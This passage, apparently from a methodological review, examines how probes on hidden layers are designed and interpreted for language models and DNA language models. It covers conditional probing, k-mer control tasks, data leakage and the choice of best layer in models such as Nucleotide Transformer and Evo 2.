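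Under this definition, a rising curve in a layer sweep means that usable information increases across layers for a stated family of probes. The claim "layer 10 represents donors better than layer 2" then applies only to that family, and a different family may rank the layers differently without contradiction. The definition assumes the best probe in the family, which a researcher can only approximate from a finite sample. Xu and colleagues bound the error in the resulting estimate of usable information, and the bound is tighter for simpler families. The theory does not determine which family to choose.

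### Conditional probing

Usable information still mixes what the model computed with what was obvious from the input. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, addressed this with a change in the input to the probe. The usual practice is to subtract the score of a baseline $B$, such as the model's input layer, from the score of the hidden state:

$$\text{Perf}(h) - \text{Perf}(B).$$

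Consider a layer that has discarded the usual tag of each word but marks exactly those words that have an unusual one. Such words are rare, so the layer scores below the baseline and the difference is negative, although the layer contains just what the baseline lacks. Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0]).$$

Here $[B;h]$ is $B$ and $h$ joined end to end, and the zeros keep the probes the same size. If performance is the negative cross-entropy, the difference estimates the conditional usable information $I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y \mid B)$, which is what the state adds for a probe that already has $B$. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText for a similar purpose, but they trained the two probes on separate inputs, which is one reason their estimates could fall below zero.

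On ELMo, the plain difference for parts of speech was 0.20 bits at layer 1 and 0.16 at layer 2. Conditioning on the input layer raised these values to 0.22 and 0.20, so half of layer 1's apparent advantage came from preserving the input better. In RoBERTa, a masked transformer with twelve layers, the plain difference suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. The conditional measure showed that the information contributed by context persists into much deeper layers, and that what fades is information the input layer already provided. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the conclusions.

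The four measures do not all rank ELMo's two recurrent layers in the same order. The last row comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who used a different corpus and a coarser set of 17 tags, so its values cannot be compared directly with those in the other rows. Within each row, however, both layers were measured on the same data.

| Measure for parts of speech | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
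| Accuracy, linear probe | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1 |
| Selectivity, linear probe | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Online code, two hidden layers | 96 kilobits | 115 kilobits | 1 |
| Conditional usable information, linear probe | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits | 1, narrowly |

For questions about depth, conditional probing is the most direct of the four, because it controls for a specified alternative explanation and measures what remains in bits. Its usefulness depends on the baseline. In the donor example, conditioning on layer 0 would achieve nothing, because the layer-0 vector at the G is always the same. The baseline would have to include the neighbouring letters.

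### Simple against expressive probes

Supporters of simple probes argue that later layers can readily use a property in linear form, and that a weak probe leaves less doubt about whether the model or the probe computed the property. They can cite the 92.8% accuracy that a network probe reached on meaningless tags. Li and Subramani's results also support simple probes. Across their models and both properties, linear probes were on average more selective than networks with 64 hidden units, even where the networks were more accurate.

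Supporters of expressive probes reply that the probed model computes with nonlinear functions and need not store its results in linear form, so a low linear score may only mean that the researcher guessed the wrong form. Hewitt and Liang themselves found that network probes were 3.3 points more accurate than linear ones at recovering grammatical links. They also noticed that the large network probe often labelled singular names ending in "s" as plural, and suspected that it was combining separate cues into a new category. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the network probe was more accurate overall in the same experiment, so the weaker probe must have misread the states more often. The overall accuracies were 97.3% and 97.2%, so the example is weak evidence for either view.

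Sutter, Minder and colleagues, including Pimentel, strengthened the case for limits in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). They studied causal abstraction, a stricter kind of analysis that looks for a mapping between the hidden states and the variables of a proposed algorithm, then tests it by altering the states. They proved that, under mild assumptions, unrestricted mappings can match any network to any algorithm. In practice, nonlinear mappings reached 100% accuracy on a language task with *randomly initialised* models. In a small network, the first layer was the easiest to match with a linear mapping, but this difference between layers disappeared with more powerful mappings. They see no principled way to trade a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. They also found that the mappings needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, so ease of extraction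 does respond to learning.

Researchers in 2026 tend to use simple probes, with a larger one as a check. *Where meaning lives* (2026) uses only linear regression, with selectivity as its main outcome. *Refit the Probe* (2026) repeats a linear analysis with a one-hidden-layer network and gets nearly the same result in a transformer (0.961 against 0.969), which rules out the probe's linearity as the cause of its main finding. *Steerable but Not Decodable* accepts a network probe's result only if its selectivity passes a threshold. Its network probes found much that the model's output matrix missed, including a word's category, in all six models. This does not establish that the information is nonlinear, because a trained linear probe could also read directions that the output matrix does not.

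In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research published in November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend using the least expressive probe that does the job, running control tasks, repeating experiments with different seeds and data splits, and reporting scores across all layers instead of only the peak. They suggest using description length to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity. They also warn against concluding from a low score that a property is absent, and call for interventions to test whether the model uses what a probe finds.

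Even when a probe has no capacity to tune, the researcher's other choices can determine the result. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined directions calculated by subtracting the mean hidden state for prompts that resemble ordinary use from the mean for prompts that announce a test. Across 36 pairs of wordings, the correlation between the score and the size of four models ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. The choice of decoys can likewise determine the result of a splice-site experiment, and neither a linear probe nor a short code corrects for poorly chosen decoys.

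## Control tasks and data splits for DNA

Hewitt and Liang gave each English word a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising thousands of words individually. Randomly labelling nucleotides instead makes the control task far too easy. With two labels and four nucleotides there are only 16 possible assignments, and a linear probe can solve all of them at any layer where the vectors for the four letters do not lie in one plane. Every probe then scores close to 100% on the control, so selectivity is roughly the real accuracy minus 100, whatever the probe's capacity. The control would be even easier in the donor example, because the researcher always probes the G of a GT and every window would get the same label. Proteins have the same problem despite having 20 amino acids, because a linear probe can fit any labelling of 20 points in general position once the layer is at least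 19 numbers wide.

Control tasks are not routine in biology. Eleven literature searches up to December 2026 (eight of arXiv, one of PubMed and two of the wider web) found no DNA, RNA or protein study that ran one as Hewitt and Liang define it, with a fixed random label for each recurring unit. A supplement may still contain one. Datta and colleagues vary their probes from logistic regression to a network with two hidden layers but include no control task.

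### Random labels for k-mers

A workable control needs a larger unit that still recurs, and the k-mer is the natural choice. The researcher draws a random label $C(v)$ once for each of the $4^k$ k-mers $v$ and assigns it to every position where $v$ occurs. In the donor example, the unit could be the three letters before the GT and the three after it, which gives 4,096 types.

The difficulty of the control task depends on $k$. If all k-mers are equally common, each 6-mer occurs 3.4 times on average in the 14,000 training windows, and 97% of test windows have a 6-mer that also occurs in training. A probe that memorised every training label and guessed the rest would score 98%. There are 65,536 possible 8-mers, so only 19% of test windows have one that occurs in training, and the maximum expected score falls to 60%. For 10-mers it is 51%, too close to chance to distinguish one probe from another.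 Real k-mer frequencies are uneven, especially around donor sites, so it is better to count the overlap in the data than to assume equal frequencies.

The nearest precedent, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, uses English text and draws one control label for each distinct pair or triple of neighbouring tokens. None of these pairs or triples recur in its test data, so the control probe does worse than guessing the mean, and its $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) is negative. Selectivity, the real score minus the control score, is therefore higher than the real score.

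### How many k-mers a linear probe can memorise

A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows how memorisation depends on the width of the model. Suppose that each of $N$ k-mers has one fixed vector of $d$ numbers, and that the vectors are in general position, meaning that no $d+1$ of them lie on a common hyperplane. Of the $2^N$ ways to label them with two classes, a linear probe can fit

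$$2\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{j}.$$

Dividing the number of labellings that a linear probe can fit by $2^N$ gives the chance that it can fit a random one. This equals the probability of getting at most $d$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. The chance is 1 when $N \le d+1$ and exactly one half when $N = 2(d+1)$. For large $d$, it drops steeply beyond that point. A linear probe can therefore typically memorise random labels for up to about $2(d+1)$ points.

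The 500-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer v2 has a width of $d = 1{,}024$, so a linear probe has an even chance of fitting random binary labels on $2(d+1) = 2{,}050$ points, about half the number of 6-mers. The chance that it can fit random labels on all 4,096 equals the chance of getting at most 1,024 heads in 4,095 fair coin tosses. That is 32 standard deviations below the mean, and the probability is under $10^{-200}$. According to *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 represents each nucleotide by 4,096 numbers, so $d+1$ exceeds the number of 6-mers and a linear probe can fit every possible labelling.

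A probe that cannot fit all the labels can still fit many of them. For a least-squares probe with $\gamma = (d+1)/N$ below 1, the fitted value of each k-mer is roughly $\gamma$ times its own label plus noise with variance $\gamma(1-\gamma)$. The probe's accuracy is therefore about $\Phi(\sqrt{\gamma/(1-\gamma)})$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The table applies this formula to three models. HyenaDNA's width of 256 follows from *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025), which expands the model's states 32-fold into 8,192 features.

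| Model | Width | Points a linear probe typically fits | Largest $k$ for which it fits any labelling | Accuracy on random 6-mer labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA (small, 32k) | 256 | 514 | 4 | 60% |
| Nucleotide Transformer v2 (500M) | 1,024 | 2,050 | 5 | 72% |
| Evo 2 (7B) | 4,096 | 8,194 | 6 | 100% |

If probes on all three models reached 90% accuracy on the real task, their selectivities would be 30, 18 and −10 points, and the differences would come from width alone. Li and colleagues showed with GPT-2 that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe, and width is one reason why.

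The assumption of one fixed vector per k-mer holds exactly only for the token vectors of a 6-mer model at layer 0. At later layers the state also depends on letters outside the k-mer, so each k-mer has many vectors and is harder to memorise. The vectors may also be far from general position. If a layer only copies the six letters into separate coordinates, the 4,096 vectors span 18 dimensions (three per letter) whatever the width of the model, and the same formula gives a control accuracy of 53%.

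Comparing the selectivity of models with different widths therefore requires correcting for width. One option is to project each model's states onto the same number of dimensions before fitting any probes, using only the training data to choose the projection. The rank limit that worked for Hewitt and Liang does not help with a two-class task, because the probe's weight matrix can have a single row, which already limits its rank to 1. Weight decay can constrain such a probe, but the right strength may differ between models. Layers within one model usually have the same width, but their states can still occupy different numbers of dimensions.

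### When the real task is also a lookup

Pimentel and colleagues' objection that control tasks remove the ambiguity of real words does not apply to many motif tasks, which have no ambiguity to remove. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* takes its motif labels for chromosome 14 from JASPAR, a database of transcription factor motifs. JASPAR's genome-wide annotations come from scanning the DNA with position weight matrices, so each label depends only on the letters inside the motif, as the control label does. Both tasks are therefore lookups, and they differ only in how regular the mapping from sequence to label is.

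Selectivity can mislead badly here. A position weight matrix adds up one score per letter and reports a match above some threshold, so it is a linear classifier on the letters. Suppose half of all 6-mers score above the threshold. At a layer that only copies the six letters into separate coordinates, a linear probe can label the real motif perfectly but scores 53% on random labels. Its selectivity is 47 points, although the model has computed nothing. At a deeper layer that gives whole 6-mers their own directions, accuracy on random labels at width 1,024 could rise to 72%. Selectivity would then fall to 28 points, although the motif would be just as readable.

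A fairer control would use an invented motif of the same length, for example one made by shuffling the columns of the real motif's matrix. If a layer only copies letters, a probe can detect the real and invented motifs equally well, so the difference in probe performance is zero, as it should be. A positive difference would suggest that training on genomes made the real motif easier to read than an arbitrary pattern of similar complexity.

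### Copies of one motif in different contexts

To test for more than the motif itself, a researcher can hold the motif fixed and vary only its context or function. The nine letters CAGGTAAGT should occur by chance about 11,000 times along one strand of the human genome, in addition to their occurrences at real donors. If a data set contains equal numbers of real and false donors with exactly these letters, any classifier that uses only the nine letters scores 50%. The data set can also include several variants of the motif, as long as each occurs equally often in both classes. For a transcription factor, the two classes could be copies of a motif that the protein occupies in a given cell type and identical copies that it does not occupy.

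This removes the k-mer lookup by construction, but the surrounding sequences can still differ in simple ways, such as base composition. A real donor site has an exon on its left, so a probe could respond to the typical base frequencies of exons without any information about splicing. Similarly, occupied copies of a motif may lie in stretches richer in G and C than unoccupied copies do.

*Refit the Probe* shows how closely test examples can be matched when the sequences are artificial. The task was to name the type of the innermost open bracket in a string with two kinds of brackets, at positions where that bracket had opened at least eight tokens earlier. Neither the current token nor the position revealed the answer, but a probe given only the bracket counts reached 75% accuracy. The study therefore used a test set with matching counts and matching last four tokens, on which probes given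 either or both of these features scored exactly 50%. A probe on the third of four layers in a transformer that had learned to predict bracket types still reached 96%. On the same inputs, probing a transformer that had learned only the nesting depth gave 54%, so the information in the first transformer's third layer came from what that transformer had learned to compute.

Two unrelated 400-letter windows of natural DNA almost never have identical k-mer counts, but researchers can match sequences approximately. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* pairs each region that contributes to antimicrobial resistance with a region from the same assembled genome that lacks that function. This prevents the probe from succeeding just by recognising the species, though genes within one genome can also differ in composition.

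Synthetic sequences allow tighter control. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) kept the motifs of bacterial promoters constant and varied the share of A and T in the background from 30 to 80%. In every architecture, the probability that DNA language models assigned to a sequence rose steadily with its AT share, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. The models scored between 0.40 and 0.52 on sensitivity to motif position, where 0.5 is chance, while simple biophysical models did well. These results come from output probabilities rather than probes, so a hidden layer could still contain the positional information. But they show that a difference between two contexts with the same motif may be only a difference in composition.

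### What each kind of random label tests

Researchers use the name "control task" for several randomisations that leave a probe with different things to exploit.

| Randomisation | What a probe can still exploit | What it tests for |
|---|---|---|
| One random label per k-mer | k-mers that recur in the test set | memorisation |
| Real labels shuffled across all examples | nothing, unless test labels reach the fitting or the choice of probe | errors in the procedure |
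| One random label per family of related sequences | relatives on both sides of the split | leakage through similarity |
| Real labels shuffled within a k-mer, position or group | the share of positives in each group | confounding by that group |

Shuffling labels across examples is a common control, and probes trained on the shuffled labels nearly always score at chance. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) probes 13 language models for the state of the evidence they are given, a three-class task. Accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones. *Refit the Probe* shuffles whole label sequences as a test of selectivity, and finds the control at its baseline in every layer. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) also repeats the comparison with probes of increasing width, to check whether probe capacity explains its robot-control results.

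It cannot answer that question, because a network that could memorise every training window would pass as easily as a small linear probe. Memorised labels do not help with new examples, as with the random answers in *Cosine Misleads*.

Shuffling the labels also does not rule out a confound. *Family-Specialized Transformer for L-cystathionine gamma-lyase Engineering and Its Structural Interpretation* used classifiers on a protein language model's representations to separate enzymes labelled as high and low in activity. The classifiers reached an MCC of 0.642, which fell to about 0 when the labels were shuffled. The paper takes this as a sign that the signal is more than sequence length and amino acid composition. But a classifier that used only composition would also fall to about 0, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and composition too.

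Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, trained linear probes on five models of brain recordings to identify the data set that a recording came from. The probes reached an AUROC of 1.000, which fell to between 0.488 and 0.506 with shuffled labels. The signal is real, but it may come from the equipment, the site or the patients, which Zare could not separate. If patients and healthy subjects came from different data sets, a probe for a disease could use the same signal and still pass the shuffled-label test.

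Shuffling the labels reveals a faulty procedure. If a researcher uses test labels to select features, or reports the best of many layers on the test set, the shuffled score also rises above chance. Shuffling does not reveal duplicate sequences, because the two copies receive independent labels and memorising one does not help predict the other. To detect duplicates, the researcher has to give every member of a family of related sequences the same random label. Any score reliably above chance then means that the training and test sets contain related sequences.

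Shuffling labels within groups tests for a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* used this control to test whether position was a confound. For one of its two models, the average AUROC was 0.552 when the real labels were shuffled within each position. A second control on the same data measured something different, how well a probe could memorise positions. It assigned one random label to each position and gave an average AUROC of 0.615.

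For donors, the useful control shuffles labels among windows with the same k-mer, separately in the training and test sets. Suppose that 90% of the windows with one 6-mer are donors, and 10% of the windows with another 6-mer are. Predicting the more common label for each 6-mer is 90% accurate both before and after the shuffle. If the probe scores 92% on the real labels, context has added little at most. This control uses all the data, whereas a set of matched copies discards k-mers that occur in only one class.

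Some confounds do not divide the data into discrete groups. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a language model encountered benchmark questions during training, requires both a random-label control task and the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the two sets of questions. Most DNA tasks have the same form because their positives and negatives come from different parts of the genome. The obvious surface difference is in k-mer frequencies.

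### Related sequences on both sides of the split

A random split of windows is a fair test only if the windows are independent, and genomic windows often are not. The 400-letter windows around two donor sites 50 letters apart mostly overlap. Duplicated genes have similar exons, transposable elements exist in many thousands of near-identical copies, and the same stretch can appear twice, once from each strand. In data from several species, corresponding genes are also similar. If similar windows tend to have the same label, a probe can do well on the test set by matching each window to the nearest training sequence.

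The larger a test window's family, the more likely it is that a relative is in the training set. The donor example uses 70% of its windows for training, so a test window with one relative in the data set has a 70% chance that the relative is in the training set. With two relatives, the chance that at least one is there rises to 91%, and with three it is 97%. Leakage can also distort a layer curve, because recall is easiest from the layers that best preserve the identity of a sequence. An early peak could then reflect recognition of relatives rather than of the motif.

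Protein researchers encountered this problem years ago. *UDSMProt* compared a random split with one that kept the members of each UniRef50 cluster together, and its language model's performance depended strongly on which split was used. Each cluster groups proteins that share roughly 50% or more of their sequence. In the enzyme study above, the similarity check used 20,000 pairs sampled from 11,189 sequences, and median identity was only slightly higher within a class than between classes. This check offers weak protection, because most random pairs are distant relatives even when every sequence has a near-copy somewhere in the dataset. The relevant measure is the similarity of each test sequence to its *closest* training sequence.

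DNA studies differ in how much they check for overlap between training and test data. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026), which tries to reconstruct DNA from pooled hidden states, verified that no sequence occurred twice and that no coordinates overlapped between its training and test sets. These checks catch duplicates and overlapping windows but miss gene copies with a few differences. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (Civale, Bagdanov and Magi, 2026) used the existing splits of 57 benchmark data sets and states that these may contain genomic overlap. Holding out entire chromosomes prevents overlap, but similar gene copies on different chromosomes can still end up in both sets. Grouping sequences by similarity and assigning each group to a single set prevents both problems if the similarity threshold is strict enough. *Screening of Biosecurity Features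 in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* keeps whole genomes or species on one side of the split.

Related test sequences also make results look more precise than they are. An accuracy of 85% on 4,000 independent test windows has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. If the windows come in families of four that the probe gets right or wrong together, the effective sample size is 1,000 and the standard error doubles. *Inter-Model Semantic Hub* (2026), which transfers representations from a DNA model into general language models, accounts for this by resampling whole groups of related sequences 2,000 times to calculate its confidence intervals.

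Splitting the labelled data does not change which sequences the model was trained on. HyenaDNA was pretrained on the human reference genome, so its training data probably included every human test window. That training did not use the labels, but a probe result on these windows may not hold for sequences that the model has never processed.

### Picking the best layer

Even with a clean split, choosing the best layer by its test score inflates the reported score. Suppose that 24 layers are equally good and that each measured MCC contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of 24 such values lies on average 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring layer looks about 0.06 better than it is. Which layer scores highest is also a matter of chance. In practice, all layers share a test set, so their errors are correlated. With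 a correlation of 0.75, the inflation halves to about 0.03, which is still as large as many differences between layers.

Datta and colleagues report an average MCC of 0.449 for layer 20 of the Nucleotide Transformer on splice sites and 0.441 for layer 11. The standard deviations across five random seeds were 0.029 and 0.032, so the difference of 0.008 between the averages has a standard error of about 0.02 and does not establish that one layer is better than the other.

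They also measured how much the scores changed when they chose the probe and pooling method on validation data instead of the test set. The change was less than 0.01 on six of seven HyenaDNA tasks. On the seventh, the enhancer task, the score fell from 0.524 to 0.479. Both procedures chose the same probe and pooling method for that task, so the drop must have another cause, such as the smaller training set or the seeds. The 0.524 score had a standard deviation of 0.064 across seeds.

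Baselines can benefit from the same selection. Civale and colleagues compared frozen DNA models with classifiers that use k-mer frequencies. When they chose the best $k$ for each data set after seeing the results, the k-mer classifiers beat NTv3 on 20 of 57 data sets, HyenaDNA on 49 and DNABERT-2 on 54. With $k$ fixed at 6, those numbers fell to 13, 40 and 44. The ranking of the models did not change, but choosing $k$ afterwards made k-mers look stronger than any version of them that could be used in practice.

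Making all choices before using the test data prevents inflated scores. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* does this with nested cross-validation. It sets the penalty on the probe's weights using only the training folds, and keeps all states from one question in the same fold. *Inter-Model Semantic Hub* fixes one layer for each language model in a written plan. The rule for choosing the layer failed for one model during development, and the plan records its replacement, which was made before any test items were built.

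Choosing a layer on a validation set avoids inflating the reported score, but it does not make the choice of layer meaningful. If several layers are equally good, the choice depends on noise in the validation scores. In *Refit the Probe*, the best layer of a small network switched between the third and fourth with the random seed, because the probes were perfect at both. The study therefore reports the shallowest layer within 0.5 percentage points of the maximum. That tolerance suits probes close to 100% accuracy. With noise of 0.03 MCC, it would have to be several times wider, and for many DNA tasks the result would be a range of layers instead of one.

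## Layer-by-layer probing of DNA language models

Most researchers who have probed DNA language models layer by layer wanted good features for a prediction task. Their papers tend to name the best layer without reporting results for every layer, so readers can't easily tell how much better that layer was, or where in the model a property first becomes easy to extract. Still, several of these studies suggest that the last layer is often a poor choice for probing.

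### Ten layers of the Nucleotide Transformer

Dalla-Torre, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) ran the largest layer-by-layer sweep in *Nucleotide Transformer*. They trained two models with 500 million parameters (24 layers) and two with 2.5 billion (32 layers), and tested them on 18 classification tasks with human DNA. Ten of the tasks concern histone marks, mostly chemical tags on the proteins that DNA winds around. Five concern promoters and enhancers, and three splice sites.

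For each task, Dalla-Torre and colleagues probed ten layers of each model, using logistic regression and neural networks with up to two hidden layers. They tuned the probes by cross-validation on the training chromosomes and scored them on chromosomes 20 and 21. Running all 760,000 probes took two and a half days on 3,000 processors. They found this slower than fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the model itself on the labelled data.

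The final layer never gave the best score. If all ten layers were equally good and the tasks were independent, the final layer would not be the best on any of the 18 tasks about 15% of the time, so a single model's results could be due to chance. If the finding holds for each of the four models separately, there are 72 cases and the probability falls to 0.05%. The true probability is between these two figures, because the histone tasks resemble one another and the models share much of their design and training data.

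In classifying enhancer types, the best and worst layers differed by as much as 38% in relative terms. If the best layer had an MCC of 0.50, for example, the worst would have 0.31 if the difference is relative to the best layer, or 0.36 if it is relative to the worst. The choice of layer can therefore matter a great deal, but this gap does not measure how much performance is lost by using the final layer, since the worst layer may well have been an early one.

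With the best layer for each task, the probes did as well on five tasks as a convolutional network trained from scratch, and better on eight. The layers were chosen by test score, which somewhat inflates the probes' results. Dalla-Torre and colleagues also fitted logistic regression to the raw tokens and to pooled token counts. The pooled counts are in effect a 6-mer composition baseline, and they report only that it did much worse than the raw tokens.

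The same paper also gives numerical probe accuracies by layer, which are reported less often. The probes sorted sequences into five kinds of region: coding sequence, intron, intergenic DNA, and the untranslated stretches at the two ends of a gene's RNA (the 5′ and 3′ UTRs). The accuracies were as follows.

| Layer | 500M models (two) | 2.5B, human genomes | 2.5B, 850 species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46–0.48 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
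| 5 | 0.53–0.58 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.61–0.66 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 17 | 0.65–0.67 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 21 | 0.63–0.66 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 25 | none | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 29 | none | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Accuracy rises quickly up to about layer 13 and then hardly changes. In all four models, the last layer measured is at most 0.03 below the best one, a much smaller decline than "never the best layer" might suggest. However, the curves stop three layers before the end, so they would miss any drop there.

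Weak final layers also occur in models outside DNA. *Superior Molecular Representations from Intermediate Encoder Layers* (2025), a study of models for chemical structures, cites work by Skean and colleagues in which intermediate layers of language and vision models outperformed the final layer by up to 16% across 32 tasks.

### The late fall in Evo 2

One DNA model shows a much sharper decline. In *GUANinE v1.1 reveals complementarity of supervised and genomic language models*, Robson and Ioannidis (2026) tested dozens of frozen models with linear probes. The tasks included predicting how accessible a stretch of human DNA is, how strongly evolution has conserved it, and how much expression a yeast promoter drives. For the human tasks, they tuned the probes on chromosome 21 and tested them on chromosome 22.

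Layer 26 of 32 worked best across the tasks in the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2. Layers 25 and 27 occasionally scored higher on the tuning data, which Robson and Ioannidis attribute to overfitting. Performance dropped sharply in later layers, which they deleted to fit the model onto their hardware. They saw no such drop in any other model, including Caduceus. They suspect a quirk of the architecture, such as missing residual connections (the steps that add a layer's output to its input) or specialised late layers, but they did not test this. All their probes were linear, so a probe with a hidden layer might still find the information in the late layers.

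This finding could change the benchmark's ranking, because Robson and Ioannidis used a well-chosen layer of Evo 2 but the last layer of every other DNA language model. On conservation among mammals, Evo 2's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.767 with the true values, compared with 0.756 for the 500-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer v2. If the last layer is as poor a choice in v2 as it was in the original models, using an intermediate layer might put v2 ahead. Evo 2's lead over sequence composition is much safer, because GC content alone reached 0.381 on this task and a classifier on 5-mer frequencies reached 0.494.

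*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) also settled on layer 26, but for a different task. The classifiers had to decide whether a single position lies in an exon or an intron, using data from 94 species, with each species kept entirely in the training, validation or test set. Of all the layers, the one with the highest validation accuracy was block 26 in Evo 2, layer 24 of 32 in the larger Nucleotide Transformer, and block 3 in Evo 1, the predecessor of Evo 2. Evo 1 was trained on microbial genomes, which rarely contain introns, so its deeper layers may have had little to add to the local sequence pattern. The best depth for a property therefore depends on the training data as well as the architecture.

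This search was better designed than most, but it was small. With 150 positions from each of about nine validation species, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, even if all positions are independent. That is precise enough to distinguish block 26 from block 3 if the curve is steep, but probably not from its neighbours.

The developers also searched the 40-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 for the layer most useful for identifying damaging mutations in *BRCA1*, a gene linked to breast cancer. They averaged each layer's hidden states over 8,192 nucleotides, separately for the normal and mutated sequences, and gave both averages to a probe with three hidden layers. Block 20 of 50 performed best, with an AUROC of 0.92. They chose it by its performance on the test set, which contained a random fifth of the mutations. Because the split was random, one substitution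 at a position could be in the training set and another in the test set, so a large probe could score well by learning which parts of the gene tolerate change. The best layer was at 40% of the depth here and at about 80% in the smaller model, a difference that may reflect model size, the task or the probe.

Other researchers have to choose a layer from such results. *Benchmarking genomic foundation models for binary classification of gene fusion breakpoints* uses layer 20 of the Nucleotide Transformer and block 28 of the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2. If both studies number the blocks the same way, block 28 is past the point where Robson and Ioannidis saw performance collapse. But the benchmark uses the output of one component inside that block, so the collapse may not occur there.

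### Promoters and splice sites in frozen models

Datta and colleagues measure how close a probe on a frozen model can come to the same model after fine-tuning. They divide the probe's score by the fine-tuned score and call the result recovery. Their probes use the final layer's output, pooled in several ways. The table gives recovery in percent, based on F1. The last column is a three-way task (donor, acceptor or neither) that is also included in the splice average.

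| Model | Promoter average | Splice-site average | Combined splice task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 98 | 60 | 55 |
| Nucleotide Transformer (500M) | 95 | 80 | 70 |
| GENERATOR-v2 | 100 | 88 | 79 |
| Omni-DNA | 98 | 72 | 46 |

GENERATOR-v2 (1.2 billion parameters) and Omni-DNA (116 million) are newer DNA language models. In all four models, a probe on the frozen model performs nearly as well as fine-tuning on promoters but much worse on splice sites.

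Most of the fine-tuned scores come from other publications, whose procedures may have differed. Datta and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned DNABERT-2 with the same data, pooling and classifier as for the frozen probe. On promoters, the frozen probe reached an F1 of 94.8 and the fine-tuned model 97.2. On the combined splice task, the scores were 49.6 and 95.3. Differences between publications therefore cannot explain why the gap is so much larger on the splice task. On enhancers, the frozen probe did better than the fine-tuned model, with an MCC of 0.595 against 0.541.

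The table's HyenaDNA average of 60% is doubtful because it includes a score of 0.475 on splice acceptors, whereas the same model reaches 0.736 on that task in the comparison of pooling methods. Using the higher score raises the average to 69%, but the gap between promoters and splice sites remains.

Recovery also understates the gap because both scores include what random guessing would achieve. If guessing gives an F1 of 50 on a balanced two-way task and 33 on a balanced three-way task, subtracting these amounts from both scores lowers DNABERT-2's recovery from 98% to 95% on promoters and from 52% to 26% on splice sites.

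Datta and colleagues say the contrast arises because promoters differ from other DNA in their overall composition, which pooling preserves, whereas a splice site depends on a few letters at one position. This is plausible, but they included no composition baseline, so their results do not show how much of the promoter score comes from composition.

Changing the pooling helped but did not close the gap. Another pooling method beat the plain mean on 14 of 18 tasks for the Nucleotide Transformer and on 13 for HyenaDNA, though these counts are based on the best test scores. Datta and colleagues also changed each nucleotide in turn and recorded how far the probe's prediction moved. When they pooled only the five tokens with the longest vectors, predictions moved 1.24 times as much as with the mean in both DNABERT-2 and the Nucleotide Transformer. Averaging evidently dampens local signals, although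 a more sensitive prediction is not necessarily more accurate.

### How strong is the evidence for a best depth?

Datta and colleagues conclude that intermediate layers expose splicing information better than the final layer. They base this on a layer sweep of the Nucleotide Transformer on the combined splice task, and report results for three layers, with standard deviations over five random seeds.

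| Layer | Accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.625 ± 0.019 | 0.507 ± 0.013 | 0.441 ± 0.032 |
| 20 | 0.639 ± 0.022 | 0.527 ± 0.028 | 0.449 ± 0.029 |
| 24 (final) | about 0.60 | about 0.52 | about 0.36 to 0.47 |

The final layer's MCC range extends above the best layer's average, and its F1 is higher than layer 11's. Both intermediate layers are clearly ahead only in accuracy, by 0.025 and 0.04, and the final layer's accuracy is rounded and reported without a standard deviation. These results are consistent with either a slight decline at the end or no decline.

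The difference between layers 11 and 20, as noted earlier, is too small to favour either.

Depth looks even less important compared with the choice of readout. In the main comparison, the best probe on the final layer of the Nucleotide Transformer reached an F1 of 0.687 on this task, using the class token and a network probe. The best layer in the sweep reached only 0.527. Datta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but the most likely cause is a difference in pooling. If so, the readout changed F1 by about 0.17 at the final layer, while F1 differed by 0.02 across the three layers. A sweep with one kind of pooling may then be better evidence of which layers suit that pooling than of where the model represents splice sites.

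In *Evaluating the representational power of pre-trained DNA language models for regulatory genomics*, Tang, Somia and colleagues (2025) saw something similar on a different task. They predicted how strongly 230-nucleotide sequences drive expression in two human cell lines, using data from an experiment that measures many thousands of sequences at once. They normally probed the second-to-last layer, but when they tried others in a 2.5-billion-parameter Nucleotide Transformer, some did modestly better, particularly layer 10. The choice of probe and its input made a clearer difference. A small convolutional network that received the states at all positions outperformed linear and neural-network probes that received only the class token or the mean across positions.

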